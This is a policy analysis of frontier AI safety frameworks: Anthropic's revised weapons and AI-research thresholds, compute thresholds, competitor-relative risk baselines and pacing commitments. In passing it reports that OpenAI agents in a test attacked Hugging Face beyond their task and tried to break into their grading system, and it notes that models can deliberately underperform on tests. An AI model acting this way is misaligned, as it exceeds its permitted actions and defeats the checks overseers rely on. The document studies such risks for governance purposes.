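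### Thresholds with more than one reading

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic first added a threshold for advanced weapons programmes in March 2025. It applied to a model that could substantially improve a moderately resourced state programme's development abilities. Since May 2026 the threshold for new weapons has applied to a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it would let that team design and deploy a weapon at least as deadly as COVID-19, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few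 hundred leading specialists.

Anthropic said it changed the wording to "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording makes the question more specific, since evaluators can look for the point at which a team without a specialist gets stuck. But a model could help greatly with every other part of the work without crossing the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the chosen path was a reasonable main scenario but worried about excluding other paths.

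The AI research threshold has changed more often. Unusually for a fixed threshold, one of the two ways to cross it is to exceed a limit on the rate of progress. That limit is set in advance and does not depend on progress in safety, so the threshold is still not a trajectory-based standard.

In 2024 Anthropic tried to quantify this speed. It estimated that from 2018 to early 2024, more computing power had multiplied effective compute by 4.2 a year, better algorithms by 2.8, and improvements after the main training stage by 3, for a combined increase of about 35 times a year. Two years of progress at that rate would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000. Anthropic would count the threshold as crossed if it observed or projected that increase within one year.

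The February 2026 version still referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, but readers noticed that this could mean AI doubling either the overall rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Doubling researchers' productivity can fall far short of doubling progress, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall rate.

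In July Anthropic changed the comparison. Progress in overall capabilities must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Suppose capability once grew by 10 points a year without help from AI. Computing power then becomes scarce, which would cut the rate to 5, but AI keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the rate from what it would otherwise have been, but progress is no faster than before. Under the July wording, this does not cross the threshold, which would require growth of 20 points a year. Anthropic reasoned that if a slowdown from other causes continues to offset AI's contribution, progress may stay steady rather than accelerate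 uncontrollably. It intends the threshold to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, the repeating cycle in which AI models help build more capable ones, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The reasoning fits that aim, but a company could depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold. A separate threshold, for AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage, is meant to cover some of the danger of that dependence. The new comparison is also harder to check than a comparison with the old figure of 35 times a year, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

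The other way to cross the threshold, by replacing people, became much harder. In 2024 the threshold required a model to do the work of one entry-level researcher, but in July 2026 it required a model to do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic notes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, and it had one until February.

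### The November 2026 determination

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs that its models were speeding up research but was not slowing development broadly. By contrast, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

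*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position then changed over two weeks, in successive versions of a prospectus for investors. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

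Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the newly released model and its tests, is dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also found that the model was not close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

The two statements are compatible because the system card covers one model, while the rate of progress depends on a series of models, including ones that don't exist yet. Anthropic crosses the policy's threshold if it comes to "observe or expect" the doubling. In the example above, where crossing takes growth of 20 points a year, models released so far might show growth of 18 while forecasts for the next few show 25. Anthropic would then have crossed the threshold without having released any model that proved it.

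A good reason to count forecasts is that benchmark scores, like OpenAI's numerical threshold for AI research, reveal an acceleration only after it has been under way for some time. The 2024 policy also allowed projections, so Anthropic was not introducing them in November. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. As Zinner points out, the filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when it expects it.

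Under the policy, meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop or slow its work. It called for a set of measures:

- research projects on unusually strong security;
- central records of all critical AI development, with AI checking them for threats from staff or models;
- systematic tests of how its models behave, including study of their inner workings;
- an internal team better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders whom Anthropic pays to look for them;
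- Risk Reports on all of this, reviewed by at least one independent expert body.

Anthropic had begun some of this work long before the determination. It had launched the security projects by April and, according to its roadmap, had also completed the goal for finding jailbreaks. Its automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons on its biological weapons filters. A threshold ought to encourage developers to have measures ready before they are due, but this early preparation also means that crossing the threshold changed less than the word suggests.

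The list above calls for outside review once Anthropic meets the threshold. Another clause makes a full review compulsory only when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as a model that crosses the threshold. It is unclear whether this clause applies if the overall rate of progress has crossed the threshold but no particular model has.

The 2024 policy would not necessarily have stopped Anthropic. Its minimum requirement for the AI research threshold was level 3 security, which the company had introduced in 2025. But Anthropic had also expected to need security against states and a strong case that its models were not pursuing misaligned goals. If it had adopted these as requirements and could not meet them, it would have had to restrict further training. In 2026 it said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. At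 the end of November it announced that it would voluntarily delay its next major training run by at least six weeks.

### Compute thresholds and falling training costs

Lawmakers have avoided some of the trouble with capability tests by using a simpler measure, the number of computing operations used to train a model, which a company can count from its own records. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ to define the frontier models they cover.

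Lawmakers set such thresholds in computing power as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. But better algorithms let developers get the same capability from fewer operations. At the rate of improvement in Anthropic's 2024 policy, 2.8 times a year, the operations needed for a given capability fall tenfold in about 2.2 years. A model trained just under the legal threshold would then match one that had earlier needed ten times as many operations. If improvements after the main training stage also cut the requirement threefold each year, the tenfold drop takes about 13 months.

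In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, disclosed on X that most of the Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and often far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, expected that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations.

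Developers still need enormous amounts of computing power for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. But they can spread it over many runs, so the size of one run has become a poor guide to what the resulting model can do. McCandlish's claim covers only "most" models, so some may exceed 10²⁶, and many of those below it could still exceed the EU's lower threshold.

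In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ operations to train. With algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ offsets only about 2.2 years of improvement. The proposal also includes a test of company size (at least $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending), which does not become easier to evade as algorithms improve. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities. That would replace the outdated proxy, but it would bring back the problem of tests that cannot settle whether a model has crossed the threshold.

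### The charge of unjustified confidence

Some critics think the problem goes deeper than badly chosen thresholds. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that the frameworks make developers appear to understand the danger much better than they do. They examined five frameworks, including Anthropic's from March 2025. Their work appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its warnings about advanced AI, but the views are their own.

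Collman and colleagues mainly object that companies list the risks they can foresee but never estimate the total. Anthropic promised a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat, yet the same policy left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding calls for a wider estimate of the risk and does not justify leaving it out. Anthropic could have justified excluding persuasion by showing that the chance of catastrophe was below a stated figure, but it gave no figure.

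They also object to how companies treat test results, which are only a lower bound on what a model can do, especially if it deliberately underperforms. Companies that write about models "reaching" a threshold should therefore write about models they *believe* have reached it. The distinction matters because a policy that acts only on detected capabilities has no response to undetected ones. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the chance that they miss a danger, fail to detect it or cannot contain it, and to stop when the total risk exceeds the benefit. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt.

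One objection is that any such number for AI would be very uncertain, and people would dispute it. Collman and colleagues welcome this, because a published number would give critics something definite to dispute. They seem right, although a number could also create false confidence if readers forgot how uncertain it was. Their wider case rests on a stronger belief, that superintelligent AI built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. A reader can reject that belief and still accept their criticism of the frameworks.

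Anthropic argues that early thresholds were always provisional and that revising them is part of learning. It calls its policy a "living document" and says it found pre-set capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its record gives this some support, since a company that had kept its 2023 rules unchanged would still be running tests it knew to be uninformative. The Risk Reports also answer part of the criticism, because Anthropic now assesses overall risk and weighs it against benefits. But it expresses that risk in words rather than numbers, so when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, readers could not tell how large the increase was.

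Finding that a test is unreliable doesn't show that the danger is smaller, so it can justify a wider safety margin at least as easily as a looser rule.

### Telling learning from retreat

Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because a company that could never loosen its rules would avoid writing strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for loosening a rule that a model is about to trigger, and he wants companies to accept some disadvantage for the sake of a rule, even one they now think is mistaken.

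One practical test is to apply the old rule to the company's newest model. If the old rule would require nothing more than the new one does, the change is a clarification. If it would require more, the judgement depends on why the company dropped the extra requirements. Evidence that the danger is smaller, or that another safeguard controls it equally well, suggests that the company has learned something. Cost, difficulty and the behaviour of competitors are reasons to accept more risk, so a change made for those reasons is a retreat, even if it is a wise one. The closer a model is to the threshold, the stronger the evidence should be.

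| Change | Main reason given | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: self-copying no longer triggers level 3 | The abilities first considered do not need such strong safeguards | Learning, if the evidence supports it |
| March 2025: Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for each next level in advance | The promise adds needless complexity | Retreat, partly offset by a new duty to review all thresholds |
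| May 2025: level 3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the relevant risks | Possibly learning, but badly timed |
| February 2026: higher safeguards become recommendations | Ambiguous tests, slow governments and requirements one company cannot meet alone | Retreat, openly explained |
| April 2026: doubled progress does not mean doubled productivity | Readers found the wording ambiguous | Clarification, if Anthropic always meant this |
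| July 2026: AI research threshold excludes steady overall progress | Steady progress is not runaway acceleration | Possibly learning, but close to a crossing |

The change of May 2025 is hard to judge. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it began to apply level 3 safeguards. It argued that misuse for weapons would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. Outsiders can evaluate this argument, which counts in its favour. But Anthropic already knew who its employees were when it wrote the stricter rule, and it cited no new finding about them in the log.

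The February rewrite is easier to classify as a retreat, but it is harder to judge whether it was the right decision. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, the world could become less safe. If so, the retreat may have been right. But this is an argument about competition, and it would apply equally well if the models were more dangerous than anyone had thought.

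The July change took effect a week before the date on which METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. Four months later, the company announced that it had met the threshold under the revised wording, so the revision is unlikely to have been meant to avoid a crossing, despite the suspicious timing. By then, however, a crossing could no longer lead to a halt in training. The test therefore has to cover the required response as well as the threshold, because a company can keep a threshold unchanged and still remove most of the response it used to trigger.

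## Standards set by comparison with competitors

Anthropic turned its stricter safeguards into recommendations in February 2026, in part because rivals might not adopt them. Other frontier developers had already written a similar concern into their policies, so their own required safeguards depend partly on what competitors have released.

Such policies rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. Absolute risk is the total. Suppose a new model would bring the yearly chance of a successful biological attack to 1.6 in 10,000. The table uses invented figures to show the chance of an attack without that model, depending on what else is available, and how much the model would add.

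| What is already available | Chance of an attack per year | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 1.0 in 10,000 | 0.6 in 10,000 |
| The best models of 2023 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| The developer's previous model | 1.3 in 10,000 | 0.3 in 10,000 |
| The riskiest rival model | 1.5 in 10,000 | 0.1 in 10,000 |

The model is equally dangerous in every row, but its marginal risk is six times as high against the first baseline as against the last.

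In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group, examined how companies use competitors as a baseline for measuring risk. They think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but that comparison with competitors needs much more scrutiny before it is accepted as good practice. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred to such comparisons in them, some only implicitly.

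### What the clauses allow

| Company | What the comparison allows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lower safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without "comparable" ones | Added April 2025; framework still in use in September 2026, with a rewrite under way |
| Anthropic | Lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without "equivalent" ones | Added October 2024; withdrawn February 2026 |
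| Google | Weaker security if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of less secure public models | In the September 2025 version |
| Meta | No "critical" rating unless the harm "would not occur without this particular model" | In force in October 2025 |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to "currently available" tools, including models anyone can download | In force in October 2025 |
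| Amazon | Counts only help beyond "publicly available research or existing tools", which may include rival models | In force in October 2025 |

OpenAI's clause has the most explicit conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done what it appears to have done, judge that lowering them "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). It may not last much longer, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

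Anthropic's 2023 clause let the company loosen its restrictions only in an emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic dropped both conditions in October 2024, though the rival still had to pose a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its contribution to the risk would then be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

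The 2026 policy has no such clause, and there is hardly any need for one, because most of the stricter safeguards are no longer binding. Comparison with competitors now matters when Anthropic decides whether to proceed. In a Risk Report, Anthropic may argue that its models add relatively little to dangers that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. If it relies on this argument while judging the industry's absolute risk to be high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The August 2026 report covered both absolute and marginal risk, which Mowshowitz welcomed.

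Meta's wording works differently and may be the most permissive of the six. If two models could each help a terrorist group carry out the same attack, neither is essential, because the group could use the other, and so neither is "critical". A competitor's release can therefore keep Meta's model below the threshold without Meta having to announce that it is lowering a safeguard. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

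A similar problem arises in liability law. In one example, a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable. Courts might apply the same reasoning to an AI company that weakens a safeguard because a rival has none. The company would also find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, since it had once thought the safeguard necessary.

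The EU's Code of Practice makes a narrower allowance, relaxing some of its requirements for a model similar to one already judged safe. This is much less dangerous than allowing comparison with any model on the market, because a reckless competitor's model should not qualify as the reference. But small differences could still add up if developers compared each new model with the latest one to pass rather than the one that was fully assessed. The Code also appears to permit comparison with openly available models when deciding how well a model must be protected against theft. That makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one anyone can download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a developer may use rivals' models to justify weaker safeguards against other dangers.

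### The case for comparing

A safeguard prevents misuse only if the people it stops cannot get the same help elsewhere. If a rival offers an equally capable model with no filters, and every would-be attacker can switch to it, a careful developer's filters may prevent no attacks. Researchers sometimes reason similarly that when several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds comparatively little risk. Those laboratories, however, face much stricter regulation than AI developers.

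Safeguards can also be expensive. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing power they use. A rival that skipped it could do about 20% more work with the same computing power. A reputation for safety can bring in customers and staff, which offsets some of the cost, but probably not all of it in a close race.

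Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument is plausible, but it also suits any company that wants to continue, and each of several rivals could use it to justify not being the first to stop.

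Comparison is also more practical, because catastrophes are rare and their absolute probability is very hard to estimate. In the earlier calculation, the yearly chance of a successful attack was roughly *n* × *p*, the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If two models face the same number of attempts, *n* cancels out of the ratio between their risks. An evaluator who doesn't know whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand can still find that one model is 5% riskier than another.

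But the ratio does not measure how much harm that 5% represents. The added risk is the number of attempts, *n*, multiplied by the difference in *p*, so it is a hundred times larger with a thousand attempts than with ten. OpenAI's condition that a change must not "meaningfully" increase overall risk depends on this absolute amount, so a comparison alone cannot satisfy it.

### What a company would have to know

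To use a clause like OpenAI's properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as it seems, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that copying them would add little risk. Williams and colleagues point out that the frameworks do not explain how companies would establish any of this.

Companies struggle to assess even their own models, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. For a rival's model, they may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. Safeguards are even harder for outsiders to judge, because developers keep some of them secret and can reach the same level of protection by different methods. Commercial pressure also gives a company a motive to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors'.

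Even with perfect information about a rival's unguarded model, a developer could not be sure that removing its own safeguards would add no risk. Attackers may not know which model is easiest to misuse, or may lack the skill and equipment to run it. Suppose that 100 groups want help with an attack, and only 30 of them know about the rival's model and can use it. While the developer's filters hold, 30 groups get help. If the developer removes its filters because the help is "already available", all 100 get help. Attackers may also combine two models with different strengths to do something that neither could help with alone.

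The argument from availability is weaker still for harms that do not involve an attacker. If a model gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, regardless of what rival products are available. The risk of losing control of a model also accumulates across models. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, and adding a second like it roughly doubles the probability. With six such models, the total would be almost 6% if the chances were independent. The models might also interact and make one another more dangerous, which would raise the total further.

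### How small increases add up

A competitor-relative standard can fail even when every company measures accurately and follows the rule. Suppose a new model may be up to 5% riskier than the riskiest model on the market, and every developer uses the full allowance. If the riskiest model starts with a risk of 1, the limit is 1.05 for the next release, 1.05 × 1.05 for the one after that, and 1.05 to the power *k* for the *k*th.

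| Releases | Permitted risk | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.22 | 22% |
| 8 | 1.48 | 48% |
| 12 | 1.80 | 80% |
| 24 | 3.23 | 223% |

If a rule lets each new model add 5% to the risk already on the market, twelve releases can raise that risk by about 80% without any developer breaking the rule. The pace depends on the whole industry's releases, so six developers that each release two models a year could reach that increase in a year. If they took turns, each developer's new model would be about 34% riskier than its last one, yet each could report that it had added only 5% to the risk on the market.

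Measurement errors speed up this increase in risk. If every developer overestimated the risk of the riskiest existing model by 5%, each release could be about 10% riskier than that model actually is. Risk would then more than triple over twelve releases. Williams and colleagues call this gradual increase a "boiling frog" dynamic, and distinguish it from a "race to the bottom", in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow. The formula also covers a race to the bottom, because a single release with a risk of 3 would immediately raise everyone else's limit to 3.15.

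OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent such a race, but it compares safeguards, not the remaining risk. In the earlier notation, risk is capability (C) divided by safeguards (S). Suppose a rival's model has C = 60 and S = 20, for a risk of 3. A model with C = 80 and S = 21 would have stronger safeguards but a higher risk of 3.8. Only the condition about overall risk could rule this out, and OpenAI has not attached a number to it.

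### Baselines that tighten a rule

European transport regulation has a relative rule that works in the opposite direction, called *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). It requires a new system, such as a railway, to be no more dangerous overall than the existing state of the art. The rule has no 5% allowance to accumulate, and it preserves improvements. If each new system happened to be 5% safer than the one before, and the next had to match it, risk would fall by about 46% over twelve systems.

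Whether a relative rule raises or lowers the limit on risk therefore depends on both its baseline and the size of any allowance. Suppose the models on the market have risks of 1, 1.5 and 2, and the developer's own is the one at 1.5. The table shows the limit for the developer's next model under different rules, and how a rival's release would affect each limit.

| Rule for the next model | Limit now | If a rival releases a model with risk 3 | If a rival releases a model with risk 0.5 |
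|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% above the riskiest model | 2.1 | 3.15 | 2.1 |
| No riskier than the developer's previous model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| No riskier than the safest model | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A reckless release loosens only a standard based on the riskiest competitor, while a standard based on the safest competitor is the only kind that a careful release tightens. Some pollution laws use the safest-competitor approach, judging polluters against the best performers in their industry. A rule like this for AI would need some adjustment for capability, because the safest model on the market may just be one that can't do much.

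The middle rule is another form of trajectory-based standard, because if risk is C divided by S, risk does not rise as long as S grows at least as fast as C. The rule therefore accepts whatever risk the developer started with.

Comparisons with competitors can also raise the standards in Anthropic's current policy. These comparisons apply mainly to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match or exceed their overall protection, again delaying if necessary.

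The second promise is easy to escape because it applies only if all competitors meet the standard, so one careless company releases Anthropic from the duty to match the rest. If five competitors each have an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five do is only about one in three. A separate promise applies if even one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match it, but does not have to delay anything.

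### Possible repairs

The simplest way to stop the drift is to fix the date of the baseline. If no model could be more than 5% riskier than the riskiest model of 2023, the limit would still be 1.05 times that model's risk after twelve releases. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons uses a fixed baseline, which is what a team could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A baseline that moved forward once a year would only slow the drift to 5% a year.

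A fixed baseline date has to apply to the required safeguards as well as the threshold. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but its competitor clause lets the required safeguards change with the market. A model can therefore remain High by the 2021 standard while the safeguards required for it become weaker. Old baselines also become harder to test against, since evaluators need a comparison group that has not had help from newer AI tools.

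Public notice would make the drift visible, but twelve notices that each reported a 5% increase would look harmless. Reporting each company's total increase since a fixed date would be more useful, because the twelfth notice would then show an increase of about 80%. Notice can also backfire, because a company that announces weaker safeguards gives its rivals some of the evidence they need to weaken their own. Somebody therefore has to be able to respond to the notice. Anthropic requires approval from its board and Trust, which adds a check before the decision, but both are part of the company's own governance and neither oversees the industry.

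An absolute ceiling is the strongest of these fixes. If no model could have a risk above 1.5, the eighth release in the example would pass at 1.48 and the ninth would fail at 1.55, whatever competitors had done. Applying the ceiling requires estimating absolute risk, which comparison was supposed to avoid, though a rough estimate might be enough to stop a long upward drift in risk. The ceiling would also have to account for the number of models, since six models just below it can together pose far more risk than one.

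A ceiling that one company sets for itself does not solve the original problem, because its rivals can continue past the point where it stops. A ceiling that binds every developer would remove most of the reason for competitor clauses. Anthropic comes close to this conclusion in its policy, where it says that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

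## Commitments that tie capability growth to safety progress

Even if a ceiling bound every developer, they could still approach it as fast as they liked. By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry also wanted "pacing", meaning control over that speed. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build models above a given level of capability.

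Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause. A pause halts progress, which may later resume from a worse position, while pacing means choosing a speed and changing it as society becomes more or less able to cope. But he thinks nobody yet knows how pacing would work in practice. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three things safe development needs: progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capability. Most pacing commitments restrain capability to allow more time for safety work, but they differ in how much they depend on evaluating risk.

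### Four designs

A gate bars a developer from going beyond a stated level of capability until it has met a named safety milestone. A waiting period keeps a new model out of certain work for a set time after training. A ratio requires safety to improve at least as fast as capability. A schedule gives target dates for finishing particular pieces of safety work.

Suppose a developer can finish a new model every 90 days, each 20% more capable than the last, while its safeguards become 10% stronger in the same time.

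| Design | Effect in the example | Closest real text |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | If the milestone takes 200 days, the next model arrives 110 days late | OpenAI's call for safeguards at "successive capability thresholds" |
| Waiting period | With a 14-day wait, the next model is on time and its successor is up to 14 days late | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| Ratio | The next model arrives about 82 days late, once safeguards are also 20% stronger | Amodei's proposed block on models without matching safety gains |
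| Schedule | No delay, even if the developer misses a date | Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap |

The ratio causes an 82-day delay because safeguards that improve by 10% every 90 days need about 172 days to improve by 20%. This calculation depends on the example's numerical measure of safety. A real developer would have to find such a measure before it could apply the rule.

A waiting period is much easier to check, since doing so requires only the dates and a record of how the company used the model. But a company can wait the required time without making anything safer. A schedule deals with safety work directly but does not hold capability back.

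Gates are similar to capability thresholds, and some texts fit both descriptions. A capability threshold usually requires the developer to show that a particular model has strong enough safeguards, while a gate may require it to wait for progress in safety research as a whole. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed such a gate, in a statement quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). All developers would stay below a common limit, based partly on how well their models predict text, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A higher limit would then apply.

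### Amodei's argument for slowing down

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing the growth of capability so that risk prevention could keep up. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a group of OpenAI agents, during a test, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, no better aligned, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

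He did not favour a slowdown when people proposed one in 2023. He thought developers would have had little use for the extra time, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these problems directly. If pacing gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it to work on alignment, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk.

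The September plan, which would not halt training, had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first. He noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

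In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The last two are trajectory-based standards.

The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. According to a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei wanted a principled line between routine uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, and the extreme in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, which he thinks no company should attempt.

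Amodei aptly compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each model must help build the next, a 14-day wait between the end of one model's training and its first use on its successor limits the chain to 26 new models a year. A 60-day wait limits it to six, and a 90-day wait to four. The wait makes little difference while each generation still takes months to build, but it would matter far more if AI cut that time to a few days.

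The pacing principle would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". "Corresponding" could mean proportional to the growth in capability, which would make the rule a ratio, or sufficient for the level of capability reached, which would make it an absolute threshold. In the earlier example, the first developer's capability and safeguards both grew by 50%, so its model would pass under the first reading. It would fail under the second because its safeguards reached only 30 when the threshold required 40.

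### What Anthropic promised and what it is trying out

Anthropic announced several steps of its own alongside the November essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists them all, including restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models and repairs to more than 18,000 security flaws in the company's systems.

| Step | What Anthropic says it is doing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Keeping each model that advances the frontier out of capability research for 14 days after training | A promise about each such model, adopted as an experiment |
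| Pretraining delay | Starting its next model in January instead of November | A decision about one model, which it may extend |
| Staff | Moving dozens of technical staff, then more than 100 others, to safety and security work | Partly complete |
| General releases | Holding back new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve | A temporary promise with a condition |

Parekh describes all the voluntary steps as experiments. In the essay, Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and describes the steps as a whole as a start on "voluntarily following this framework", which Anthropic hopes to formalise over time. Anthropic has promised to observe the waiting period after training each frontier model, but by calling it an experiment, it has left itself free to end the practice.

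The wait applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security teams can use a new model immediately, which is sensible because they need to study it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the release pause is meant to let safety and security keep up with development. The pause should reduce misuse by the public, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from using an unreleased model to build the next one. Its condition for release is also vague, because classifiers that "improve" could improve by any amount.

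The pretraining delay has a clearer minimum. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, so it delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. This combines a waiting period with a condition for proceeding, although Amodei did not define the higher standard in his announcement. He also wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

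Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay sets Anthropic back. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. One commenter there wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public. That is some protection against an outright lie, but not against a delay that fits the company's plans. The staff transfers are harder to dismiss because they take people, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build models.

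Anthropic was also speeding up when it made these promises. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that the company was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before. At that rate, six weeks of work produces about as much progress as twelve weeks did a year earlier, so a six-week delay holds back more capability but gives safety researchers the same amount of time.

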